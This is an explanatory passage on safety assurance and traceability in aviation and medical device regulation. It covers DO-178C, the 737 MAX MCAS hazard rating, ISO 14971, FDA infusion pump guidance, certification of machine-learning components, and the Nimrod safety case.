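As with hazards and mitigations, engineers must be able to trace the links between requirements and code in both directions. When they trace the code back to the requirements, they might find a leftover workshop routine that opens the thrust reverser for cleaning but isn't mentioned in any requirement.

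They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the tests never reach a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

Some requirements have no parent in the chain. Suppose the landing-gear signals flicker on rough runways, and a programmer decides that the software should keep the last steady reading for two seconds. The system requirements do not include this behavior, so under DO-178C it is a *derived* requirement. The software team has to explain it and send it to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. They might notice that if a pilot touches down and immediately takes off again, the software would treat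 the aircraft as still on the ground during its first two seconds in the air. A derived requirement can introduce a hazard at the bottom of the chain, and only this step puts the requirement before people who know what the rest of the aircraft is doing.

DO-178C does not give software a failure probability. It states that a software level is not a failure rate, so engineers cannot enter level A software in a fault tree as "10<sup>−9</sup>". The reverser calculation above includes the valve and the lock but has no number for the software. Regulators accept level A development as sufficient for catastrophic hazards based on engineering judgement and past experience, and no measurement of a particular program could confirm that it is sufficient. The chain of links also cannot reveal a wrong requirement at the top, just as timing tests could not show that an infusion pump's battery alarm left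 a nurse enough time.

### The final assessment and the pilot's part in it

Once the design is complete, engineers carry out a system safety assessment to check that the aircraft meets the targets they set. They replace estimated failure rates with figures for the actual components and confirm the assumed effects of failures, using tests where necessary. The FAA expects the record to list each failure condition with its severity and probability, and to trace the work behind those conclusions. That includes the reasons for each severity rating, the precautions against common-cause failures, the sources of the failure rates, and any action the crew must take.

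When a safety analysis relies on the crew to respond to a failure, the manufacturer has to verify that the aircraft gives the necessary indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If the indication is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the response as successful, whereas the hospital in the earlier example had to estimate what share of omissions its clinicians would catch.

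### Where aviation does use safety cases

An airliner does not need a safety case, which is a single argument that the aircraft as a whole is safe. The manufacturer submits analyses, test results and statements of compliance, and the regulator decides whether the aircraft meets each rule. The regulators who wrote the rules believe that an aircraft that meets all of them will be safe enough.

Other parts of aviation do require such an argument. Under EU Regulation 2017/373, an air traffic service that changes its equipment or procedures must give "a complete, documented and valid argument" that the change will meet its safety criteria and continue to do so. British drone operators have had to submit an "operating safety case" for riskier flights, although since 2025 the Civil Aviation Authority has been moving them to a more standardised risk assessment. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft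 also had a safety case when a fire destroyed one of them over Afghanistan in 2006.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a hazard can go through the whole certification process with the wrong rating. Its engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

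On 29 October 2018, a wrong reading from that sensor caused MCAS to push the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, a wrong reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Boeing had identified the hazard years earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's functional hazard assessment included unintended activation of MCAS and rated it as major in the normal flight envelope, the range of conditions an airliner usually flies in. Boeing had used a simulator to check how pilots would respond, but the test only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and did not reproduce the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In a real failure, that fault would also shake the control column to warn of a stall and trigger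 alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the accident crews, unlike the simulator pilots, faced several problems at once.

The rating determined how closely anyone had to examine the design. Under the FAA's current guidance, most conditions rated hazardous or catastrophic need a detailed analysis, but a qualitative assessment can be enough for a major one. The rule that no single failure may cause a condition applies only to catastrophic ones. In their 2019 final report on Flight 610, Indonesia's accident investigators found that the assumptions about how pilots would respond followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Those assumptions and an incomplete review of other cockpit effects had made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable.

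Boeing had internal evidence to the contrary. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, according to the committee.

A search for missing links would probably not have caught the error, because the hazard had a severity rating, a mitigation (the pilot's response) and evidence (the simulator tests). The weakness was in what the evidence covered. If Boeing had rated the hazard as catastrophic, the rule would have prohibited a single-sensor design, however reliable the sensor. The record was also hard to review as a whole. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators convened by the FAA, found that the documents submitted for certification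 did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

Boeing later changed the software to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time the nose rises too high. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, and the FAA did so in its 2024 guidance. In that guidance, the FAA also asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, but it still allows them to treat a response as successful once it has passed the checks.

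### Machine learning

Much of this process works unchanged for machine learning. The FAA points out that a system can be complicated inside and still fail in only a few ways. A system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind, can give a false alert, give misleading information or stop predicting. A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image can miss it, report one that is not there, or put it in the wrong place. Engineers can rate each failure without knowing how the network works.

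Requirements are hard to trace into a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often millions of them, which a training program adjusts until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. The code that applies the weights is short and easy to trace, but the same code with different weights could look for tumours in X-rays. No individual weight carries out the requirement "find the runway in rain", so a reviewer cannot trace that requirement to the weights that satisfy it, or pick a weight and find out what it is for. Measuring code coverage helps little, because a single image can exercise almost all of the code.

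*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, describes the gap in similar terms. Existing standards assume that people design software for other people to understand and audit, and that its source code can be traced to functional requirements. Neither assumption holds for a trained model. The model may also have learned behaviour that would count as a derived requirement if a programmer had written it down, but because nobody has, developers can't send it to the safety engineers.

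#### EASA's proposals

EASA's main approach to machine learning is *learning assurance*, which it set out in successive versions of a concept paper. Developers trace requirements through the data instead of through the model's weights. They define the conditions in which the system has to work, such as types of runway, weather and light, and derive requirements for the data from them. They then check that the data cover those conditions, train the model, and test it on data kept out of training. A reviewer can find the images of wet runways at dusk and see how the model performed on them, even without knowing which weights handle that condition. Requirements can therefore still be traced to tests, though not through a design that a person can read. The strength of that link depends on how well the images represent real flights.

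The 2024 version of the paper covered AI that assists people (level 1) or works with them (level 2). In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue for a ten-week consultation. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers level 3, or advanced automation, where the human may be elsewhere or absent.

EASA has also started to turn these ideas into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that it contains general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for level 1 and level 2 systems. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded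 to them. A second proposal, which EASA originally planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

#### The FAA's roadmap and the industry standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and future work but no requirements for manufacturers. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A manufacturer can test a fixed model before it enters service and treat any later version as a change to the design. Test results for a model that keeps changing may become invalid while the aircraft is in use. The FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and relying on industry standards where it can.

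The most relevant of those standards is ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the 2025 draft of its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training. Developers still have to carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment calls for a level above C. This excludes machine learning from any function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, unless the system's design justifies a lower level.

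The standard is also late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

The limit at level C offers protection only if the severity ratings are right. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which is the highest severity that level C normally covers.

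## How medical device rules link risk controls to hazards

Medical device manufacturers bring the links between hazards and risk controls together in a *risk management file*, whereas airliner manufacturers spread theirs over hazard assessments, fault trees and software records. ISO 14971 requires this file, and the standard's third and current edition is ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019).

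Clause 4.5 of the standard is the most explicit trace requirement in either industry. For each hazard that the manufacturer has identified, the file has to lead a reader to:

- the analysis of the risk;
- the decision on whether the risk was acceptable;
- the risk controls and the checks that they exist and work;
- the evaluation of the residual risk.

The risk management file can take any form and can point to documents elsewhere, as long as the manufacturer can produce them promptly. Van Vroonhoven (2022) explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* that the file's links are meant to ensure completeness. An auditor should be able to pick any hazard and follow its links to the end.

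### Hazards and hazardous situations

Suppose a nurse means to set a hospital morphine pump to 5 millilitres an hour, but the "5" key registers twice and the pump runs at 55. The pump and all its figures are invented.

ISO 14971 defines a hazard as any potential source of harm. In this case, the hazard is the morphine. The standard uses a separate term, *hazardous situation*, for the circumstance that exposes somebody to the hazard, here a pump feeding morphine into a patient at eleven times the intended rate. The harm is that the patient stops breathing. Aircraft engineers would probably treat the wrong rate itself as the hazard.

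The distinction is useful because morphine can reach the patient too fast in several ways. A nurse might hang a bag of stronger solution, or a damaged tube might let the drug run in by gravity. Limiting the rate that nurses can enter would not stop the flow through a damaged tube. The manufacturer therefore has to record the foreseeable sequences of events that lead to each hazardous situation, and van Vroonhoven warns against assessing these sequences together. He also warns against considering only the worst outcome, because a milder harm that happens more often can be the greater risk.

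### Splitting the probability of harm

A manufacturer can divide the probability of harm, P, into two parts:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then causes harm. This split helps show what each control does, though the standard does not require it.

Suppose hospitals use the pump for two million infusions a year. Without controls, one infusion in 10,000 would run at a dangerously high rate because of a repeated digit, and one in 20 of those would kill or seriously injure the patient. The manufacturer adds a drug library that blocks excessive rates, but nurses start 5% of infusions without selecting a drug, and no limit applies to those. The manufacturer also adds a breathing monitor, which alerts staff in time to prevent half of the remaining harms.

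| Controls | P1 | P2 | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 10 |
| Dose limit | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |
| Dose limit and breathing monitor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 40 | 0.25 |

The dose limit lowers P1, the probability of an overdose, and the monitor lowers P2, the probability that an overdose injures the patient. The two probabilities require different evidence. Engineers can study P1 by testing keypads and watching nurses program the pump. P2 depends on how ill the patients are and how quickly somebody reaches them, so the same pump could have a much higher P2 in a private home than on a ward.

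Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from calculating the "no controls" row when a control is always part of the design, because the device will never exist without it. This saves some speculative work, but the file may then not show how much of the safety comes from the built-in control, which an engineer would want to know before removing it.

Sometimes nobody can estimate the probability. Programming errors cause this difficulty in medical devices, as they do in aircraft, and the standard acknowledges that experts disagree on how to calculate the probability of such faults. In these cases, the manufacturer lists the possible consequences and works to reduce the risk without a probability estimate. Its plan must include criteria for accepting such risks.

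### Choosing and checking the controls

ISO 14971 does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The manufacturer's top management sets a policy that takes account of regulations, relevant standards and the concerns of people affected, and the project team turns it into criteria for the particular device. The manufacturer therefore has a large say in how safe its device needs to be. The standard limits this freedom by requiring the risk management plan to include the criteria, and its explanatory notes recommend setting them before the analysis begins, when the results cannot yet influence them.

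If a risk does not meet the criteria, clause 7.1 requires the manufacturer to consider controls in this order:

1. **Inherently safe design and manufacture.** The pump has up and down arrows instead of number keys, so an extra press changes the rate by one small step.
2. **Protective measures.** The drug library blocks excessive rates, or an alarm warns staff that the patient's breathing has slowed.
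3. **Information for safety and, where appropriate, training.** The instructions tell nurses to read the rate again before they press "start".

The order follows the same reasoning as the five levels in *MIL-STD-882E*.

Clause 7.2 then requires the manufacturer to verify that each control is in place and that it is effective. A test in which the pump refuses to run at 55 millilitres an hour verifies that the control is in place. The 95% reduction depends on how often nurses will select a drug from the library, which the test does not measure.

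Under clause 7.3, the manufacturer compares the residual risk with its criteria and considers further controls if the risk is still too high. Clause 7.5 requires it to check whether the controls create new risks. For example, if the dose limits are too low for patients who need unusually large doses, nurses may routinely skip the library. If they skipped it for 20% of infusions instead of 5%, the expected harms would rise from 0.25 to one a year, even though the software worked as before. Clause 7.6 requires a review to confirm that the manufacturer has considered every identified hazardous situation and finished all its work on controls.

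### Weighing benefits and adding up the risks

Suppose the manufacturer's criteria allow no more than 0.1 serious harms a year from a repeated digit, and it has found no practicable way to get below 0.25. Under Clause 7.4, the manufacturer may gather data and literature to determine whether the pump's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The benefits might include steadier pain relief than nurses can provide with injections. If they do not outweigh the risk, it remains unacceptable unless the manufacturer changes the pump or restricts its use, perhaps by excluding patients with breathing disorders.

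Manufacturers apply the benefit-risk test only after looking for further controls, so they cannot use better pain relief to justify leaving out a practicable dose limit. Section 25.1309 of the US aviation rules has no equivalent test, so a very useful aircraft must meet the same failure targets as any other.

Clause 8 covers the *overall residual risk*, which may be unacceptable even if every individual risk is acceptable. Forty hazardous situations, each expected to cause 0.25 serious harms a year, would together be expected to cause ten. Van Vroonhoven adds that a control shared by two independent risks may also be unacceptable at this stage, as the drug library might be if it guarded against both mistyped rates and wrong concentrations.

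Manufacturers must consider the overall risk but need not calculate it. They can compare the device with similar products or ask a team of engineers and clinicians for a judgement, using a method and criteria from the risk management plan. The 2019 edition requires them to weigh the overall risk against the benefits in one step, whereas the previous edition had two steps and left it unclear which criteria applied.

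Before the device goes on sale, people with the appropriate authority at the manufacturer sign a report confirming that the team carried out the plan and that the overall residual risk is acceptable. Unlike *MIL-STD-882E*, ISO 14971 does not require a user representative to agree. The manufacturer must instead tell users about significant residual risks, and hospitals and doctors decide whether to use the device.

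The manufacturer must keep collecting information after the sale. If hospital records show that nurses skip the drug library more often than expected, it must review the file and decide whether to reassess the risk.

### How the standard enters US law and review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its Quality Management System Regulation replaced decades-old rules on 2 February 2026, as Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) describes. The old rules mentioned risk analysis only once, as part of checking a design. The new regulation incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, which covers a manufacturer's whole quality system and refers to risk management throughout. *FDA Town Hall* (2026), an attendee's notes on an FDA briefing, lists the clauses on planning, design and purchasing among those that deal with risk.

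ISO 13485 requires a documented risk management process and refers to ISO 14971 in a note. The US regulation does not make ISO 14971 compulsory, so clause 4.5 of ISO 14971 is not US law. However, FDA recognises ISO 14971 as a consensus standard, so manufacturers can use it to support their applications.

Inspectors check the process at the manufacturer's premises. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* now lets them see reports of internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rules exempted. An inspector could therefore find out whether the company's own auditors had noticed a gap in a risk file and what managers did about it. FDA will not accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of its own inspection.

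A further standard for device software, IEC 62304, extends the trace into the program. The jamb tool manages these links, and its documentation, *Risk Management Integration*, gives the chain as hazard, risk control, software requirement and test. For the morphine pump, the requirement might be "reject any rate above the limit for the selected drug", with tests just below, at and above each limit. IEC 62304 also grades software by the harm it could contribute to, and manufacturers must assume when grading it that the software will fail.

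Before selling most medium-risk devices, a manufacturer files a 510(k) submission for FDA to review, showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA's 2023 guidance on software recommends a risk management file for every submission that includes device software, and sets two levels for the rest of the documentation, Basic and Enhanced. Enhanced is for devices whose software, if it failed, could expose someone to a probable risk of death or serious injury, assessed before the manufacturer applies any risk controls. FDA says infusion pumps generally need Enhanced documentation.

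### The infusion pump guidance

FDA went further with infusion pumps because of their safety record. Between 2005 and 2009, it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. In 2010 it wrote to manufacturers about design deficiencies, published draft guidance and began what FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* describes as a broader effort to address persistent safety problems.

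FDA's final guidance is *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014). The most common problems in the reports were software error messages, user errors, broken parts, failed batteries and alarms, and delivery of too much or too little fluid. Manufacturers sometimes recorded the cause as "unknown", but later analyses traced many of these cases to design problems that could have been corrected during development.

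FDA recommends that a pump manufacturer present its safety information as a safety assurance case, built from claims, arguments and evidence. The case should cover the pump's intended users and conditions of use. For this purpose, FDA defines the system to include the tubing, any connected network, the surroundings, the user and the patient. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a confusing screen or a noisy ward from its analysis.

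#### From four system hazards to their causes

The guidance starts with four system hazards: infusion delivery error, incorrect therapy, biological or chemical contamination, and traumatic injury. It then lists more specific hazards and possible causes under eight sources. These are some of its examples, in simplified wording:

| Source | Hazard | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Air in the infusion line | Staff did not fill the tubing with fluid properly |
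| Environmental | Pump malfunction | Interference from a mobile phone |
| Electrical | Overheating | Faulty heat sink |
| Hardware | Wrong dose value entered | The filter for repeated key signals fails |
| Software | Missing or false alarm | Incorrect alarm thresholds |
| Mechanical | Wrong dose value entered | A key sticks |
| Biological and chemical | Drug loses potency | The drug clings to the pump's materials |
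| Use | Pump programmed incorrectly | The user strikes a key twice |

A wrong dose can come from the hardware, a mechanical part or the user, so a manufacturer that analysed only component failures would miss user errors. FDA also lists hazards created by mitigations, such as warnings so frequent that users ignore them and dose limits that users work around because the limits do not suit the current treatment. It offers the lists as examples and expects each manufacturer to look for more hazards in complaints, recalls and incident reports about similar pumps.

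#### One hazard from claim to evidence

For the invented morphine pump, the part of the case that deals with repeated digits might run as follows:

- **Main claim:** The pump is adequately safe for adults receiving morphine on hospital wards.
- **Claim about the system hazard:** The manufacturer has adequately addressed the causes of infusion delivery errors.
- **Claim about this cause:** A repeated digit is very unlikely to give a patient a dangerous dose.
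- **Argument:** The pump ignores a second signal from the same key within 50 milliseconds, which deals with electrical faults in the keypad. A person who strikes a key twice usually takes longer than that, so the drug library provides a separate control. The breathing monitor covers infusions that nurses start outside the library.
- **Evidence:** Engineers supply bench tests of worn keypads, tests of the limit for every drug, a study of nurses programming the pump, and records from a hospital trial showing how often they select a drug.

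From the argument, a reviewer can see that the keypad tests cover only double presses caused by electrical faults, and that the other evidence has to cover those caused by human error. Without the argument, the reviewer might assume that the tests covered both.

FDA also expects manufacturers to justify the pass criteria for these tests. For example, a manufacturer should explain why the morphine limit is 10 millilitres an hour rather than 20, since a limit could be too high even if the device enforces it perfectly. FDA considers a traceability analysis useful for showing completeness. The analysis should demonstrate that every identified hazardous situation has at least one control and that the manufacturer has verified and validated all the controls in the final design.

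A single weak warning would satisfy a requirement for one control per hazardous situation, so the manufacturer also has to show that the control is enough. FDA recommends a separate argument, often called a *confidence case*, that the hazard analysis is complete. In the earlier boiler diagram, "all credible hazards have been identified" was an unsupported assumption. A pump manufacturer would have to support that statement by describing the methods it used, the people who took part and the incident data they searched.

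FDA reviewers compare the case with reports from pumps already in use. If the manufacturer claims that nurses select a drug for 95% of infusions, but reports on a similar pump suggest that they often skip this step, reviewers can question that specific claim. FDA advises manufacturers to build the case alongside the pump, when the keypad is still easy to change, and to maintain it throughout the pump's life. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for the industry, provides a worked example of a case in its guide TIR38.

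#### What force the guidance has

The 2014 guidance is nonbinding. It uses "should" for recommendations, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. According to the Federal Register notice that announced the final version, the 2010 text was a "special control" draft. Special controls are requirements that FDA can impose on a type of medium-risk device.

Manufacturers still have a practical reason to follow FDA's guidance. The law requires them to show that a new or significantly changed pump is as safe and effective as an existing one, and the guidance describes how FDA would like to receive that evidence. FDA expects most changes to a pump to need a new 510(k). A manufacturer whose older pump has no safety case should write one when submitting a modification.

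FDA tried the approach on 30 submissions filed between April 2010 and August 2012. FDA reports that manufacturers took longer to answer its questions, but that it cleared more pumps, saw fewer withdrawals, and did not significantly change its own review time. These results do not show whether the pumps harmed fewer patients.

### AI-enabled devices

Manufacturers can use the same ISO 14971 process for AI tools that count as medical devices, though some AI tools used in health care fall outside device law. AAMI and the British Standards Institution (BSI) publish a companion guide, 34971, on applying the process to machine learning. The guide keeps the process unchanged and adds examples of hazards for manufacturers to consider, such as clinicians who trust the output too much and training data that do not represent some groups of patients.

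A hypothetical program flags suspected bleeding on brain scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first. The hazardous situation is that a scan showing a bleed waits in the ordinary queue. Testing how often the program misses a bleed helps the manufacturer estimate P1, but P2 depends largely on how long the queue is. A missed flag may delay the reading by ten minutes in one hospital and six hours in another, so a residual risk estimate for the first hospital could be far too low for the second.

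In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the 67-page draft covers risks, data and the user interface over the whole life of a product. FDA asks for a risk management file and draws attention to risks from information that users lack or misunderstand. For instance, a radiologist using the bleeding detector might assume that an unflagged scan is clear, when the program only sorts the queue. The draft also includes recommendations on bias and on monitoring performance after sale.

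FDA has been slow to finalize the draft guidance. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the final version on FDA's "B-list" of documents to be published as resources permitted before the end of September 2026. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) reports that it was still a draft in May 2026. Like the pump guidance, a final version would contain recommendations rather than legal requirements.

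#### Planning a model update in advance

Manufacturers often want to retrain a model after it goes on sale. A significant change normally needs a new submission, which can take months. Since December 2022, US law has allowed FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one.

FDA first finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance for AI-Enabled Device Software*) and issued a further final version in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Its agenda for fiscal 2026 also includes guidance on such plans for medical devices in general (NSF, *FDA's Roadmap for Guidance Documents 2026*).

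A plan has three parts. For the bleeding detector, they might contain the following:

- **Description of modifications:** The manufacturer will retrain the model to work with a new brand of scanner. The program will still only sort the queue.
- **Modification protocol:** The plan specifies how the team will collect and label new scans, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It also sets the results that the new version must achieve.
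- **Impact assessment:** The manufacturer explains the benefits and risks of the change, such as missing more bleeds on scans from the existing brand, and how the tests address those risks.

FDA recommends that the plan show which parts of the protocol apply to each modification. A reviewer can then trace each modification to its risks and tests before the new model exists.

The details of the tests matter a great deal. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the model and tries both versions on 400 scans that contain bleeds:

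| Scanner | Scans with bleeds | Found by current version | Found by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing brand | 300 | 291 (97%) | 285 (95%) |
| New brand | 100 | 80 (80%) | 96 (96%) |
| Both | 400 | 371 (93%) | 381 (95%) |

The new version finds more bleeds overall but misses six more on the existing brand of scanner, which may be the only brand most current customers own. The update passes if the plan requires only that the program find at least 95% of all bleeds, but fails if the plan also requires that the detection rate not fall by more than one percentage point on either brand.

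The difference on the existing scanners could be due to chance, so the plan should specify how many scans the test needs and how the team will allow for uncertainty. FDA can examine these choices before anyone knows the results, and the manufacturer cannot quietly drop the limit for each brand afterwards. If the update fails, the manufacturer can retrain the model and repeat the tests as the protocol allows, or it can send FDA a new submission with evidence for releasing the update as it is.

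## Whether assurance cases have made systems safer

An assurance case can prevent an injury only if it reveals a gap that engineers would otherwise miss and somebody closes it in time. Some evidence, mostly from inquiries, audits and regulators' experience, suggests that cases reveal gaps. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, lists problems that HSE has found in safety cases in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. They include major hazards that nobody had identified, assumptions without justification, and weak treatment of software and human behaviour. The list gives no counts, and HSE might have found the same problems by reviewing ordinary safety documents.

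There is much less evidence that assurance cases reduce harm to people. Sujan and colleagues cite studies that found a lack of evidence for safety cases as a tool of regulatory oversight. The Health Foundation, a British charity, describes structured thinking about risk among clinicians as a potential benefit, which is reasonable to hope for but is not a measured result.

Serious accidents are so rare that simple before-and-after comparisons are unreliable. Suppose a fleet of aircraft averages two serious accidents a decade, and its operator adopts safety cases that have no effect at all. If accidents happen independently, the chance of one or none in the next decade is:

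e<sup>−2</sup> × (1 + 2) ≈ 41%

Regulators tend to introduce safety cases along with new inspections, training and rules, so even a real improvement in safety could have several causes. An operator could easily see its accidents halve and credit the safety cases when something else was responsible. It would be easier to test whether safety cases help reviewers find gaps. Researchers could plant the same gaps in two sets of safety documents, one with a case that traces mitigations to hazards and one without, and count how many gaps reviewers find in each.

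### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and entered a compartment that contained a very hot air pipe. The valve and the pipe were both working as designed, so probably no component failed.

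British military aircraft had needed a safety case since 2002, and the Nimrod's was finished by 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team the third, while the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, although they could have corrected several of the claims that the Military Aviation Authority describes:

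| Claim in the safety case | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and did not cover some sections at all |
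| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air pipe, was in both groups. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team then went through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave found that preparing the case became a paperwork exercise because people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after flying successfully for 30 years.

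Before the final phase, a search of the hazard log for open hazards would have found H73 and revealed the gap. Once the team had rated the hazard as tolerable, the same search would have missed it, much as a search for missing links would have missed the wrong severity rating for MCAS.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230. Supporters of safety cases can therefore blame the people who did the work rather than the method. But the case may also have made the danger harder to see. The Military Aviation Authority points out that a false claim that a compartment has fire suppression can discourage people from thinking further about fire.

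Some of these faults were already known on the railways. Lord Cullen led the inquiry into the 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

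#### What changed afterwards

Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish safety cases, and in 2017 he still called them "invaluable". He recommended that the armed forces:

- rename them "risk cases", because their purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety;
- write them in-house and give front-line operators and maintainers a major role;
- keep one concise case for each type of aircraft, backed by a single risk register.

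The government kept the name, arguing that people understood it and that a new one could cause confusion. It gave ownership of each in-service safety case to the senior officers responsible for flying the aircraft, but still relied on manufacturers for the initial design case. The MAA External Audit Panel assessed the changes in its 2012 report, *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. It found that operators and maintainers were increasingly involved, but did not examine in detail whether the cases had become shorter.

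The new regulator later commissioned research into safety cases, and the findings were reported in 2016. The regulator had recognised that safety cases were "all too often" still stores of evidence that didn't coherently link the evidence to the argument. Neither the panel's audit nor the regulator's manual measures whether the changes reduced accidents.

### What happened with infusion pumps

Infusion pumps offered a better chance to measure results because many companies make similar products, FDA began asking for assurance cases on a known date, and it already kept records of recalls and adverse events. The stated aim of FDA's guidance was to reduce both.

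In 2010, an FDA branch chief called early assurance cases for infusion pumps inadequate, according to an article in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says*. Richard Chapman, who headed FDA's review branch for general hospital devices, complained that assurance cases were slowing down infusion pump submissions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*.

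FDA's pilot results suggest that matters had improved by 2012. FDA also inspected all 20 registered manufacturers and reported that its findings improved overall. But the same initiative included assurance cases, inspections, a warning letter, a public workshop and software research, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

Recall figures do not show whether assurance cases have made infusion pumps safer. FDA's Total Product Life Cycle (TPLC) database lists 90 recalls of general infusion pumps posted between February 2021 and March 2026, of which 46 were Class I, the most serious category. The total is close to the 87 recalls from 2005 to 2009, but this does not establish that assurance cases had no effect, because the database entry covers only one category of pump, some of its recalls involve repair companies, and some of the recalled pumps may be older than the guidance.

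Adverse event reports are even harder to interpret. The FDA received about 199,000 reports for this category in 2021, 888,000 in 2022 and 53,000 in 2025. About half of the reports since 2021 mention a crack in the device, and about half record no clinical signs or symptoms in the patient. The 2022 peak probably reflects how companies reported one type of damage rather than a sudden rise in injuries.

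FDA could have used the cases to look for an effect on safety, for example by checking whether pumps with weak cases had more recalls later. But it stated in *Safety Assurance Case*, a filing to the White House budget office, that it did not intend to publish or tabulate the results.

#### What a case costs

Estimates of the work needed to prepare an assurance case differ widely. FDA expected a pump manufacturer to need 112 hours, or two hours for each of the 56 hazards in its draft guidance, at a cost of about $7,280. Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2014) records two higher estimates from public comments. One was 560 hours for an experienced team. The other came from an informal survey of manufacturers, whose answers averaged 12.83 person-months and went as high as 36. At 160 hours a month, that average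 is about 2,050 hours, or about 18 times FDA's figure.

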